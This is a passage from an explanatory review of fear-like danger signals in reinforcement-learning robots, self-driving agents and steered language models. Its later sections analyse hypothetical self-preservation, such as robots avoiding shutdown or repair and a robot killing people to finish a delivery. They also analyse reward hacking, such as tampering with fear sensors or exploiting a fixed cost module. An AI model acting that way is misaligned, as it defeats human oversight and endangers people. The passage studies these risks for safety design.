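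Over 50 trials, the robot reached unsafe states 0.77% of the time without a shield, 0.0156% with an ordinary shield and 0.00179% with the fear field. The ordinary shield cut the rate by about 98%, and the rate with the fear field was almost nine times lower still. Both shields knew where the holes were, so this is good evidence that the adaptive margin itself helped.

It also had drawbacks. The robot took longer to find a new route after the ice changed, because the margin blocked its old one. In two of the 50 trials, the robot never settled on a policy after the ice returned to normal. The model had failed to update properly and kept sending the robot into an unsafe state, so the robot didn't collect the data needed to correct the model. The margin also appears only after a wrong prediction, so it doesn't protect the robot from the first slip.

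### Fear in self-driving cars

*Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the constrained methods described earlier with a fear-like signal modelled on the amygdala. According to the team's university, NTU in Singapore (2024), the signal reflects both the harm the car anticipates and its uncertainty. During training, the car simulates an adversary that tries to raise this signal as high as possible. He and colleagues report that their agent had fewer safety violations than the agents they compared it with and performed comparably to 30 certified human drivers.

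Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, criticise this design because its fear depends on the current state, not on what an action will lead to. For example, a neighbouring car may be in the same place whether it is about to go straight or turn across the road, but only the turn calls for braking. Their system simulates the next few moments and chooses between two policies, one for ordinary traffic and one for emergencies. They report that it succeeds more often and recovers from collisions faster than existing methods.

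Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, tested a system called SAGE that limits the car's average fear. Several learned models predict what will happen next, and SAGE combines the predicted chance of a safety violation with the models' uncertainty:

fear = β × predicted cost + (1 − β) × uncertainty

With β = 0.5, a predicted cost of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.6 give a fear of 0.4. During training, an expert takes over whenever fear exceeds a threshold, and the car learns from the expert's actions. The threshold falls when the models' recent predictions have been poor. Hu and colleagues call this second signal "curiosity", though it makes the expert take over sooner rather than making the car explore.

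Uncertainty here is the average of the spread each model predicts around its own prediction. If one model confidently predicts a crash and another confidently predicts no crash, the measured uncertainty is low, even though their disagreement should be a warning. A limit on average fear, like one on average cost, can also be met despite short periods of extreme danger. SAGE has other protections against this, including the expert and a large penalty for safety violations, but they make it harder to tell what the fear constraint contributes.

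Hu and colleagues compared SAGE against the fear-neuro-inspired method and two standard learners, SAC and TD3, on 100 driving scenarios that none of them had trained on. In the adversarial versions, other cars behaved more dangerously, for example by suddenly cutting in.

| Method | Success, normal traffic | Collisions, normal traffic | Success, adversarial traffic | Collisions, adversarial traffic |
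|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 71.0% | 21.2% | 46.8% | 43.8% |
| TD3 | 73.4% | 20.6% | 44.0% | 46.6% |
| Fear-neuro-inspired | 83.8% | 12.4% | 63.8% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6% | 13.2% |

SAGE was only about 5% slower than SAC in adversarial traffic, so it didn't avoid collisions just by driving slowly. The standard learners were also penalized for crashes, but their penalty was only 1, the same size as the reward for one unit of forward progress. SAGE's penalty was large enough to make any unsafe trajectory score worse than any safe one. A fair test would raise the penalty for SAC and TD3 as well.

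Unlike the fear-neuro-inspired method, SAGE also had an expert during training. In another test, Hu and colleagues moved the cars to an unfamiliar route, and SAGE's performance fell less than the other methods' did, but its expert was a policy that had already trained on the new route. No experiment removed the fear signal while keeping the same amount of expert help.

Tests with a small ground robot provide a better comparison, because two of the baselines also learned from human guidance. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials across four indoor scenarios, compared with 70 and 67 for the two human-guided baselines and 47 for SAC. SAGE's advantage therefore probably came from more than expert help, though these methods also differ in how they learn. In one scenario, the expert stopped abruptly when another vehicle crossed its path. SAGE eventually learned to go around behind the vehicle,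 so it had not simply learned from its fear signal to stop.

*"Feariosity"-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier system that combines fear and curiosity. The system limits actions that look hazardous and chooses which experiences to replay by how threatening and unfamiliar they are. Hu, Mo and colleagues report better data efficiency and higher success rates in simulation and on real vehicles. The replay scheme resembles the one that did not help Lipton and colleagues' agents, so the limits on hazardous actions may explain more of the improvement.

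### Learning fear from a human pulse

All of these systems need someone to define a catastrophe, label an example or set a penalty. McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Visceral Machines*, took their signal from people's bodies instead. Stress narrows the blood vessels in the fingers and weakens the pulse there. McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict this response from what a driver sees, then added its output to the reward of a simulated car. The car learned faster and had fewer collisions during training than one given only the task reward.

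The ordinary car didn't have the human pulse data, so the comparison shows that the data were useful, but not that they worked better than the same amount of ordinary danger labelling. Drivers' bodies can react before a crash, which would let the car learn about danger without crashing first. But a pulse, like the skin responses in the Iowa Gambling Task, doesn't show whether a person is frightened or excited. If drivers' pulses rose because they enjoyed taking a bend at speed, the car might learn to avoid safe bends.

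## Should danger have its own module, separate from reward?

Intrinsic fear subtracts its penalty from the same value that stores the agent's rewards, so enough reward can outweigh the danger. This may have happened in Seaquest. Some designers therefore give danger a separate learner or module.

When a single number combines reward and danger, it can rise while the danger stays the same. On Route A, past the stairwell, the robot falls once in twenty trips, with a penalty of 100, and delivers on the rest. If the reward for a delivery rises from 10 to 50, the route's value rises from 4.5 to 42.5, though the robot falls just as often. A separate punishment learner would store −5 for the falls both before and after the change.

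A separate learner for punishment adds something new only if it learns by a different rule or enters the decision in some way other than addition. If the robot adds the two numbers before it chooses, 47.5 − 5 gives the same 42.5, and giving the −5 more weight works much like raising the penalty for a fall.

### A separate fear learner

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, built an agent from two learners. The *instrumental* learner is an ordinary reinforcement learner that receives rewards and punishments together. The *Pavlovian* learner receives only the punishments. It learns how much pain to expect in each place and pushes the agent towards withdrawal, much as people pull their hands back from a hot stove. Each action gets a score:

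score = (1 − ω) × advantage + ω × expected pain (for withdrawals only)

The advantage is the difference between the instrumental learner's rating of the action and its rating of the best one available. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, is fear's share of the decision.

Suppose going forward is the best action, with an advantage of 0, and turning back is 0.2 worse. If the fear learner expects 0.3 units of pain from going forward, turning back scores higher whenever ω is above 0.4.

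Mahajan and colleagues set ω according to the agent's uncertainty, which they measure as a running average of the size of its temporal-difference errors. They multiply this average by a constant and cap the result at 1. With a constant of 6.5, an average error of 0.1 gives ω = 0.65, so the agent usually turns back. Once it has learned the corridor and the average error drops to 0.02, ω falls to 0.13 and the agent usually goes forward.

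In the main simulation, the agent crossed a grid to reach a goal with a reward of 1. Each painful square carried a penalty of 0.1, and one move in ten went the wrong way. Over 1,000 attempts, agents with a fixed ω of 0.1 or 0.5 suffered less pain than the ordinary learner, but they took more steps as ω increased. At ω = 0.9, the agent lost track of the goal and did badly on both pain and speed. The agent with a flexible ω was almost as safe as the one fixed at 0.5 and much faster.

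The comparison favored the flexible agent. Mahajan and colleagues tuned its settings for each maze but compared it with only three fixed values of ω there. Its ω settled at 0.42, so an agent with ω fixed at that value would have been a closer match. The fear learner also had a head start, because the researchers pre-trained its withdrawal responses in the same maze as a stand-in for evolution. The ordinary learner started without knowing where the pain was.

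A T-shaped maze shows a drawback of fear that reward can't offset. The left goal gave a reward of 0.1, while the right goal gave 1 but reaching it involved at least 0.5 in pain. After discounting, the right goal was slightly better, and the ordinary learner chose each about half the time. As the fixed ω rose, the agent went right less often and so learned less about the reward there. If the designer's numbers were correct, the fearful agent was making a slightly worse choice.

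Reward cannot erase this separate fear memory, which Mahajan and colleagues call "un-erasable", but painless visits still can. At their learning rate of 0.1, about seven painless visits halve the pain the agent expects in a place.

Too much fear can increase pain. In a simulation of chronic pain, the agent started in a painful place and could stay still or head for a goal. With a constant fear weight, it often stayed where it was and remained in pain, while the agent with a flexible fear weight got out.

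A weight that falls with experience suits a maze full of small, frequent pains better than it suits rare disasters. Hundreds of uneventful trips past the stairwell would lower both the robot's average surprise and the pain it expects, so its fear signal would be weakest just before its next fall.

### Do people use fear this way?

The same researchers then looked for flexible fear in 28 healthy adults. In virtual reality, each participant met jellyfish of four colours and had to touch each one or pull back. For two of the colours, the wrong choice usually brought a painful electric shock, and the right choice avoided it 80% of the time throughout. For the other two, the shock came half the time whatever the person did, until halfway through the 240 trials, when the choice began to matter for those colours too.

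Participants received 89 shocks on average. Guessing would have brought 120, and someone who knew the rules from the start would have expected 66.

If uncertainty increases fear's influence, people should have pulled back too readily in the first half of the task and less so later. Direct tests comparing the second quarter with the fourth found no statistically significant sign of this. A participant's withdrawal bias from the second quarter was larger than one from the fourth in 45% of pairings for choices (p = 0.76) and 58% for reaction times (p = 0.15), where 50% means no difference.

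The evidence for flexible fear comes from fitting models to each person's choices. The scores below measure how well each model predicts data it wasn't fitted to, and a lower score means better predictions.

| Model | Choices only | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 8,201.5 | 12,539.1 |
| With a general preference for touching or withdrawing | 7,960.0 | 12,303.0 |
| With that preference and constant fear | 7,947.8 | 12,296.4 |
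| With that preference and flexible fear | 7,863.8 | 12,205.5 |

Flexible fear did 84 points better than constant fear on choices. The largest improvement, 242 points, came from a general preference unrelated to fear, which for most participants was a preference for touching.

Uncertainty also changed in only one direction, so anything else that changed with practice could have produced the same pattern. Mahajan and colleagues accept that a stricter test would make some jellyfish less predictable over time. Every trial ended in a shock or no shock, so the task had no rewards and can't show whether people keep danger separate from reward.

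The researchers also don't claim that a separate fear system is necessary. They accept that an ordinary learner that is more sensitive to punishment, or one that maximises CVaR, might behave similarly. They think CVaR solves the wrong problem, though correctly, because it considers only the worst outcomes. A fearful agent is still trying to do well on average, which they consider the right problem, but fear biases its choices. For an engineer, this favours CVaR, because a stated objective is easier to check than a bias.

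### Learning the worst case

The neuroscientist Ben Seymour, who worked on that study, had earlier helped design an agent whose punishment learner follows a different rule. *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (Elfwing and Seymour, 2017) describes the algorithm, MaxPain, in which one part learns what to do and the other learns what *not* to do.

Standard Q-learning values each situation by the best action available there. If the robot is at the top of the stairs, going forward brings a punishment of −1 and turning back brings 0. The best action scores 0, so the top of the stairs gets a value of 0 and no warning spreads to the corridor behind it. MaxPain's punishment learner uses the worst action instead, so the top of the stairs gets −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the spot one step back gets −0.9 and the one before it −0.81, so the warning grows as the robot approaches.

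Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, tested this difference in two small simulated worlds with only negative rewards. They used a formula with one parameter that moves it smoothly from the best action, through the average of all actions, to the worst. Punishments spread poorly through the agent's values at every setting between the best action and the average, but spread well at settings between the average and the worst.

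However, the warning forecasts the pain of an agent that is *trying* to hurt itself, which Wang and Uchibe call a pain-seeking policy, and the real agent then does the opposite. The value at a landing measures how quickly the robot could come to harm there, not how likely a competent robot is to fall. A wide landing and a narrow one the same number of steps from the edge would get the same warning, even if the robot often slips on only one of them.

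Elfwing and Seymour reported safer behaviour and substantially better early learning in a grid maze and in a version of the mountain car task, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Later versions have reached simulated robots. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, had a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, find its way through three mazes using a camera and a laser scanner. It gained 5 for reaching the goal and lost 0.5 for each collision. They compared four learners over five runs each:

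- A DQN, with one reward and best-case values, took the longest paths and had the most collisions.
- Soft Q-learning, also with one reward but set to average over actions, was much safer than the DQN, though its paths were still long.
- An earlier version of MaxPain, with separate reward and punishment learners, cut collisions quickly at first, but its collision rate varied a lot in the hardest maze.
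- The new version, in which each learner's policy also guides the other's training, learned a little more slowly at first but had steadier collision rates and competitive path lengths.

Soft Q-learning is the most informative comparison because it avoided many of the collisions the DQN had, even without a separate punishment learner. Some of the benefit credited to a danger module may therefore come from not relying on best-case values. The researchers also tuned the new version in these experiments but used the other methods with their best settings from earlier work.

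The coupling between the two learners can also fail. In a simpler grid maze, they became overconfident early in training, and the reward learner stopped punishments from spreading. The agent took risky shortcuts until the researchers added some randomness to the guidance that each learner gave the other. As Wang and Uchibe point out when they contrast their approach with constrained learning, MaxPain agents learn danger by colliding with things, so they too need some accidents first.

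### Can one reward do the same job?

There is less reason for a separate module if a designer can choose a large enough penalty. In the stairwell example, the robot prefers the safe route B, worth 3, once the penalty for a fall exceeds 130. But that threshold depends on the other rewards. If the reward for a delivery by route A were 20 instead of 10, the penalty would have to exceed 320.

In *ROSARL* (2023), the agent uses the rewards and values it has encountered to estimate how large the penalty for an unsafe state needs to be. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, that estimate replaces the environment's reward. *ROSARL* reports that, in a grid with lava and in simulated robot tasks with hazards, an agent can learn safe behaviour while still estimating the penalty. The method handles changing rewards without a second learner, although someone still has to define which states are unsafe.

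Combining danger with other internal signals needs similar care. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) penalises a robot for hard impacts, which the paper calls pain. A robot that fears every impact may never touch anything, so the researchers also rewarded it for being curious about the pain. They rejected the obvious formula for this bonus because the reward for an unexpected blow could have outweighed the penalty. Even with their safer formula, a larger curiosity bonus made the task easier to learn but led to harder impacts on average.

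### LeCun's cost module

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) sketches a more ambitious design, in which an agent plans with a learned model of the world and tries to minimise a number LeCun calls energy, or discomfort. Two parts of a *cost module* produce this number. The *intrinsic cost* is a fixed function that measures present discomfort, such as pain or a low battery. The *critic* learns to predict future intrinsic cost by comparing remembered situations with the costs that followed them.

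To plan, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module scores them. For example, a short plan past the stairwell might have intrinsic costs of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6 over three steps, and the critic might predict another 0.3 after that, for a total of 1.6. A detour might have an intrinsic cost of 0.1 at each of three steps, and the critic might predict another 0.9 because the office is further away, for a total of 1.2. The robot takes the first step of the detour and plans again.

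LeCun suggests that fear could come from the critic, because the critic predicts bad outcomes. Its prediction fits the definition of a fear-like signal, while the intrinsic cost is closer to pain. The agent simulates outcomes before acting, so it could avoid a staircase it has never fallen down, if its world model can predict falls on stairs and its fixed intrinsic cost is high for falling.

Unlike MaxPain, LeCun's design combines pain and pleasure, along with hunger and curiosity, into a single number, the intrinsic cost, so a pleasant enough result can still cancel a painful one. His design instead separates the fixed definition of discomfort from the learned prediction of it. He wants the definition fixed so that the agent's behaviour can't drift as it learns. But he also lets another module, the configurator, adjust the intrinsic cost for different tasks, which leaves one way for the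 agent's idea of danger to change.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) applied the planning half of the proposal to real robot arms, using a world model learned from video. The planner looks for actions whose predicted result most resembles a picture of the goal. This objective has no term for pain or damage, so the results don't test LeCun's account of fear.

### What should the fixed cost contain?

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argues that LeCun leaves out the hardest part, which is what to write into the intrinsic cost to make a capable agent kind or controllable. Byrnes says nobody knows how to do this. LeCun suggests, for instance, that the agent could feel good when people nearby are happy. Byrnes imagines building this by having people rate video frames for how happy the humans in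 them look, training a network to predict the ratings, and freezing that network inside the cost module. An agent could then keep that cost low by strapping people to beds and keeping them on a morphine drip.

The same difficulty applies to detecting danger. A frozen detector that learned about stairs from photographs of one building might miss a spiral staircase, and repeated falls would not correct it because it can no longer learn. The critic could still learn, but only to predict the dangers that the detector flags.

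LeCun's cost module takes as input the agent's own summary of the situation, which could represent the people's real condition and not only their smiles. But that summary changes as the agent learns, so a fixed module may score it wrongly unless the designer also fixes the parts of the agent that the module depends on.

Another reply is that the cost can include firm rules. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the things that cause discomfort. Including rules in the cost would help with those a sensor can check, such as a speed limit near people, but it wouldn't help much with a rule against harming them, since the agent would need a reliable measure of harm.

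Byrnes also anticipates the defence that LeCun's paper was only a sketch and that every part of it needs more work. He answers that the motives of such a capable system are too important to treat as one detail among many.

### Machines with something to lose

Discomfort can also be defined by the state of the body. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, which Keramati and Gutkin set out in a 2014 paper, the agent has target levels, called *set points*, for internal variables such as energy and temperature. Its *drive* is its distance from those targets, and its reward is how much the drive falls.

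Suppose the delivery robot's targets are an 80% charge and a motor temperature of 40°C. It now has 50% charge and a motor at 80°C, so the gaps are 30 and 40:

drive = √(30² + 40²) = 50

The robot rests on its charger, reaching 56% charge and 72°C. The gaps are now 24 and 32 and the drive is 40, so the reward is 50 − 40 = 10. If the robot had already been at both targets, the same six points of charge would have taken it past its charge target, for a reward of −6. The value of charging therefore depends on the robot's needs, and a programmer doesn't have to set a separate reward for each situation.

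This reward resembles the potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues. If the robot's drive goes from 0 to 50 and back, the rewards are −50 and +50, which cancel without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, an immediate recovery leaves a loss of 5, and a recovery ten steps later leaves a loss of about 33. Discounting makes the robot avoid long periods of strain, so a designer who sets the discount factor too close to 1 would also make the robot less careful.

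The drive measures how bad things are now. The agent's estimate of how much the drive will rise works more like fear. With that estimate, a homeostatic robot could learn to turn back before its battery runs low.

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) argue for making machines more vulnerable. They suggest that an intelligent agent needs self-preservation as a goal of its own, and that a soft body full of sensors could give it a continuous sense of how well it is doing. A soft robot could detect strain early, whereas a rigid one may register nothing until a part breaks. Man and Damasio hope such a machine would care about the consequences of its actions and cope better with unfamiliar surroundings.

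Earlier warning of damage is an advantage, but Man and Damasio only propose the idea and don't test it in an experiment. Their argument also concerns harm to the machine, which is a poor guide to the harm it causes. A robot that hits a concrete wall registers more strain than one that hits a child. If strain were its only measure of danger, it would learn to avoid the wall more carefully than the child. A designer who wants the robot to protect people has to give it some measure of human safety.

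### What affective architectures have been tested on

Many other designs let emotion influence an agent's memory, attention or planning, but their tests rarely concern danger. Li and colleagues mostly report results on accuracy, speed and how people respond to such systems.

| System | Role of emotion | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Affective memory network | Groups and keeps memories by emotion | Accuracy of 51.1% against 46.1% without emotion on one dataset, and 89.3% against 80.0% on another |
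| Emotional memory for a language model | Recalls memories with a similar emotion | Accuracy on a personality benchmark rose from 0.375 to 0.500 |
| Emotional path planner | Changes a robot's speed and distance from things | Different speeds and completion times |
| Expressive assembly robot | Apologises and shows emotion | People found it more personable, but the task took longer |

The path planner comes closest to a test of caution, since a robot that slows down or keeps its distance might hit fewer things. But speed and completion time don't show whether it had fewer collisions. The assembly robot mainly displayed emotion to people, so its result has little bearing on a fear-like signal that changes decisions.

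The older survey by Moerland and colleagues gives three reasons for building emotions into learning agents: faster learning, better communication with people and tests of emotion theories. Safety isn't among them, so the good results in this literature provide little evidence about whether emotion makes agents safer. Evidence about safety comes mainly from systems built to avoid harm, such as MaxPain and the driving agents.

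### Lowering the signal instead of the danger

An agent penalized for fear can reduce the penalty by moving away from the danger or by interfering with the fear signal. Suppose the delivery robot receives a penalty of 5 × f at each step and needs four steps to pass the stairwell. If its distance sensor puts f at 0.6, the total penalty is 12. If the robot first spends one step turning the sensor towards the wall, for a penalty of 1, f drops to 0.05 and the four steps add only 1 more, for a total of 2.

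Looking away may also make a fall more likely. If the chance rises from 5% to 10%, the robot loses another 5.5 on average, because each extra fall turns a reward of 10 into −100. It still comes out 4.5 ahead, so ordinary reinforcement learning would teach it to look away. Sanchez and colleagues' agents escaped their fear penalty in a different way, by walking into the road, which ended the episode.

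An agent can still get around an unchangeable cost module by changing what the module receives. Byrnes gives the example of an agent whose fixed module rewards it for seeing happy people. The agent discovers that films of happy people also trigger the reward, then edits the films until odd textures push the module's output far higher than any real person could. A fixed module is easier to exploit in one respect, because a trick that works once will keep working.

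A designer can reduce the problem by computing fear from the agent's model of the world rather than directly from its sensors. LeCun's planner could do this. If the world model still represents the stairwell after the camera turns away, the predicted cost stays high. This works only while the model keeps track of the stairs, and it may stop tracking them if training also rewards it for producing low costs.

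Mahajan and colleagues' agent has a different protection, because its fear changes which action it chooses but never enters the instrumental learner's reward. The agent therefore gains nothing by lowering its fear, though it could still gain by blocking the sensor that reports pain, which does enter the reward. Removing the incentive to lower fear may be the best argument for a separate danger module, but their experiments didn't give the agent any way to interfere with its own signals.

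### Could fear of damage become a motive to survive?

A robot that avoids damage may also avoid people who want to switch it off or repair it. *Suffering due to self-needs*, a chapter by the computer scientist Aapo Hyvärinen, explains how easily a programmer could create a survival drive. The programmer only has to set a large penalty for being destroyed and a smaller one for any state close to destruction. These penalties, which nearly match the definition of a fear-like signal, keep the robot well away from threats.

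Researchers disagree about whether a survival drive could arise without anyone programming it. Some argue that animals fear death because natural selection removed those that didn't, and that most AI systems have no such history. Others argue that almost any goal gives a sufficiently intelligent agent a reason to survive. In Hyvärinen's example, a large robot is on its way to buy milk when a car is about to hit it. The robot destroys the car, killing the people inside, because otherwise it couldn't deliver the milk. He adds that training methods that copy evolution could produce a survival drive more directly, since they keep the agents that last long enough to reproduce.

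Byrnes applies the second argument to LeCun's cost module. An agent that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it, and one that dislikes pain has a reason to gain control over anyone who might cause it. He thinks removing those two drives wouldn't be enough, because an agent that only wanted to design a better solar cell would also need to keep running. Fear of damage is therefore one of several sources of the problem.

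A separate danger signal can still make a robot more likely to resist human intervention. A robot rewarded only for deliveries has no incentive to resist a technician once the last parcel has arrived. If the robot is also trained to avoid a damage signal, and opening its casing triggers that signal, it has an incentive to drive away even then.

Whether a robot tries to avoid being switched off depends partly on how its designer scores that event. A robot that expects a reward of 2 on each of another 100 trips would lose 200 if it were permanently switched off. A robot that expects only fear penalties would be better off switched off, but it may also try to stay on if the designer counts a loss of power as damage worth −300. A designer could exclude authorised shutdowns and repairs from the danger signal and aim it at harm to people. This would remove the extra motive that comes from fear,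 but the robot would still have any motive to keep running that comes from its delivery rewards. Experiments that threaten language models with shutdown test such motives more directly.

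## Does a fear representation make a language model more careful?

Engineers designed the danger signals in MaxPain and the driving agents. In a language model, training on human writing produces patterns of internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts, without anyone designing them. Anthropic found 171 of these patterns in its model Claude. Researchers can strengthen one of them while a model works and see whether its decisions become safer.

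### Finding and adding an emotion direction

A language model processes its input in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or piece of an image as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. To find an *emotion vector*, researchers usually average the model's activations on emotional material and subtract the average on neutral material.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, averaging (5, 1, 2) for frightening photographs and (3, 1, 4) for neutral ones. Subtracting the neutral average from the frightening one gives the fear vector, (2, 0, −2). *Steering* adds a multiple of this vector to the layer's activations as the model runs. At a strength of 0.5, activations of (4, 2, 3) become (5, 2, 2). The prompt and the model's learned weights stay the same.

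*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared methods for extracting emotion vectors from small open models. The vectors were more distinct when a model wrote emotional stories than when it read prepared passages, and the middle layers worked best. But opposite emotions did not have opposite vectors, so subtracting a fear vector is not the same as adding calm. Even in the model that separated emotions best, the vectors for happy and sad had a cosine similarity of 0.32, where −1 would mean exact opposites.

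The right steering strength is also hard to find. When Jeong steered an angry GPT-2 passage towards calm, doubling the strength from 0.01 to 0.02 cut a separate classifier's estimated probability of anger from 94.5% to 4.1%. In one version of Llama 3.2, raising the strength from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the text's *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable its wording is, from 15 to 1,870. A strongly steered model may therefore behave differently because it no longer works properly.

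### Fear steering in building inspection

Zhou's study of earthquake damage is the clearest test of whether fear steering improves safety, because it measures false alarms as well as detected dangers. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first writes a structured report from photographs of a building, rating six hazards such as leaning or partial collapse. It then receives that report, three similar past cases and the relevant inspection rules, and assigns a tag of green (safe), yellow (restricted use) or red (unsafe).

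Zhou derived the fear vector from photographs that people had labelled by emotion, using 211 frightening scenes and 211 neutral ones. Zhou first removed scenes that resembled disasters or damaged buildings, because a vector that only detected rubble would have made the result trivial. This excluded 45% of the frightening photographs. Before trying the vector on any test building, Zhou fixed the steering strength at 0.5, half the average difference between a frightening and a neutral scene. At twice that strength, the model's accuracy at recognising emotions in photographs fell from 61% to 34%.

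The test set had 65 buildings, 37 of them unsafe. Without steering, the model gave 10 red tags, all of them correct. With fear steering, it gave 38, of which 28 were correct. The share of unsafe buildings it caught rose from 27.0% to 75.7%, but it also red-tagged 10 of the 28 buildings that were safe or needed only restrictions.

Zero false alarms call for the correction introduced in the first section, which gives these rates:

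| | Adjusted hit rate | Adjusted false-alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10.5/38 = 0.276 | 0.5/29 = 0.017 | −0.594 | −2.115 |
| Fear steering | 28.5/38 = 0.750 | 10.5/29 = 0.362 | 0.674 | −0.353 |

The criterion c therefore fell from 1.35 to −0.16, which means the model needed far less evidence to call a building unsafe. Discrimination, d', fell from 1.52 to 1.03. The steered model was more cautious in that it gave up some usable buildings to avoid missing dangerous ones, but it was no better at telling the two apart.

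As with the robot's stairwells, whether that is an improvement depends on how common the danger is. In this test set, 57% of the buildings were unsafe, and steering found 18 more of the unsafe buildings but added 10 false alarms. If only 50 buildings in 1,000 were unsafe, steering would, at the same rates, find about 24 more of them and add 339 false alarms. It would then be an improvement only if missing an unsafe building were at least 14 times as bad as closing a safe one.

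The unsteered model's strong reluctance to give red tags also matters. If a model with a d' of 1.03 started with a neutral criterion of 0 and shifted by the same amount, it would red-tag 98% of unsafe buildings but also 84% of the others. Zhou gives the same warning about systems already close to the right setting.

### Was fear responsible?

Adding any vector to a model's activations might disrupt its decisions, so Zhou repeated the test with a random vector of the same length. Zhou also tried subtracting the fear vector. In a third comparison, Zhou left the model unsteered and lowered the probability of "unsafe" required for a red tag until the model gave 38 red tags, the same number as with fear steering.

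| Condition | Unsafe buildings found (of 37) | False alarms (of 28) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Random vector added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| No steering, lower threshold | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

The model found only two more unsafe buildings with the random vector (p = 0.46) and one more with a happiness vector (p = 0.84), and neither difference was statistically significant. Subtracting the fear vector eliminated red tags, which supports the idea that this direction affects the decision. The d' of −0.11 in that condition is meaningless, though, because discrimination can't be measured when the model never gives a red tag.

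These controls rule out some explanations, but they don't show that the effect is specific to fear. Zhou had planned to compare fear with sadness, another unpleasant emotion. Every strength of added sadness made the model label nearly all photographs as sad, so none was usable. People also rated the frightening photographs as slightly less emotionally intense than the sad ones. The vector may therefore represent unpleasantness in general. It may also represent danger in the scene, since frightening photographs are more likely than neutral ones to show something dangerous.

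Zhou tested only one random vector at the strength used in the main test, and five more at twice that strength. The most effective of the five raised detection by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 62.2 for fear, but five comparisons are too few for a statistically significant result, however large the gap.

Zhou also identified 256 individual neurons that seemed to matter for recognising fear. Switching them off made the model worse at recognising frightening photographs but barely affected its recognition of other emotions. When Zhou switched off or amplified the same neurons in the building task, the number of unsafe buildings the model found changed by only one. Neurons that matter for recognising fear in a picture can therefore have almost no influence on a decision about danger.

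### Did discrimination really fall?

The fall in d' is weak evidence that fear steering damaged the model's judgement, because it depends on very few buildings. If the unsteered model had raised a single false alarm, its d' would have been 1.03, the same as with fear steering.

The unsteered model's d' also changes with the threshold, from 1.52 when the model gives 10 red tags to 0.53 when it gives 38, although the underlying probabilities are identical. d' should stay the same as the threshold moves if the evidence for dangerous and harmless cases has the same bell-shaped spread, as the usual formula assumes. When this assumption fails or the sample is small, a comparison at one threshold can mislead. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a method that allows for unequal spreads and compares performance across many thresholds. In its 168,000 trials with three language models, changing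 the *temperature*, which controls how random the models' answers are, changed both sensitivity and the criterion, so researchers can't assume that a setting affects only one of them.

The fairest comparison in Zhou's study is between the two conditions with 38 red tags. The steered model found three more unsafe buildings than the model with the lower threshold and raised three fewer false alarms. Zhou sees this as the practical reason to use steering and attributes the threshold's poor result to badly calibrated probabilities. But a threshold depends only on how the model ranks the buildings, so rescaling the probabilities wouldn't help. The steered model may have ranked them slightly better, but with so few buildings, each d' has a standard error of about 0.3, and the gap of 0.5 could be chance.

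There is also reason not to expect better discrimination, because Zhou added the same vector at the same strength for every building. The amount of added fear therefore contained no information about which buildings were dangerous, just as the delivery robot's low battery raises f equally at stairwells and doormats. A fear-like signal as defined here would rise for the dangerous buildings. Zhou's experiment shows what turning up a fear representation does, but not whether the model's own fear activity already tracks danger usefully.

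In another of Zhou's tests, better descriptions of the damage made the model more accurate. When it received the dataset's published damage reports in place of its own, it found 23 unsafe buildings, 13 more than before, with no false alarms. Its d' rose to 2.42, although its criterion of 0.91 meant it was still reluctant to call a building unsafe.

### How steering changed the reports

Zhou steered each stage separately to find out where fear had its effect. Compared with no steering, the model found 17 more unsafe buildings when steered only while describing the photographs, and one more when steered only while choosing the tag. It found 18 more when steered in both stages.

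In the second of these tests, the model received the same report, past cases and rules as it had without steering. If the report describes minor cracks and the rules treat minor cracks as acceptable, the model has little room to decide differently. Fear during the first stage could change the report's description of the building, and the unsteered second stage then based its decision on the altered report. An inspector who read that report would also be relying on a description influenced by fear.

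More severe damage descriptions seem to explain little of the change in tags, since changes in reported severity correlated only weakly with changes in the final tag (0.31). Adding fear raised the average total hazard score from 5.02 to 6.57, but subtracting fear also raised it, from 5.31 to 6.60, while eliminating red tags. The reports also changed in ways unrelated to caution. The steered and unsteered reports gave the same construction type for only 27 of the 65 buildings, although some mismatches may reflect formatting errors, since only about half of the reports in either condition had the required structure.

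It is still unclear which changes in the reports produced the extra red tags. The criterion c describes the answers of the whole system, so a fall in c doesn't show that a threshold moved inside the model. An inspector who exaggerates every crack and one who closes buildings over small cracks would both have a low c.

Fixed rules in the second stage offer little protection if something distorts the description they apply to, so Zhou suggests monitoring the first stage.

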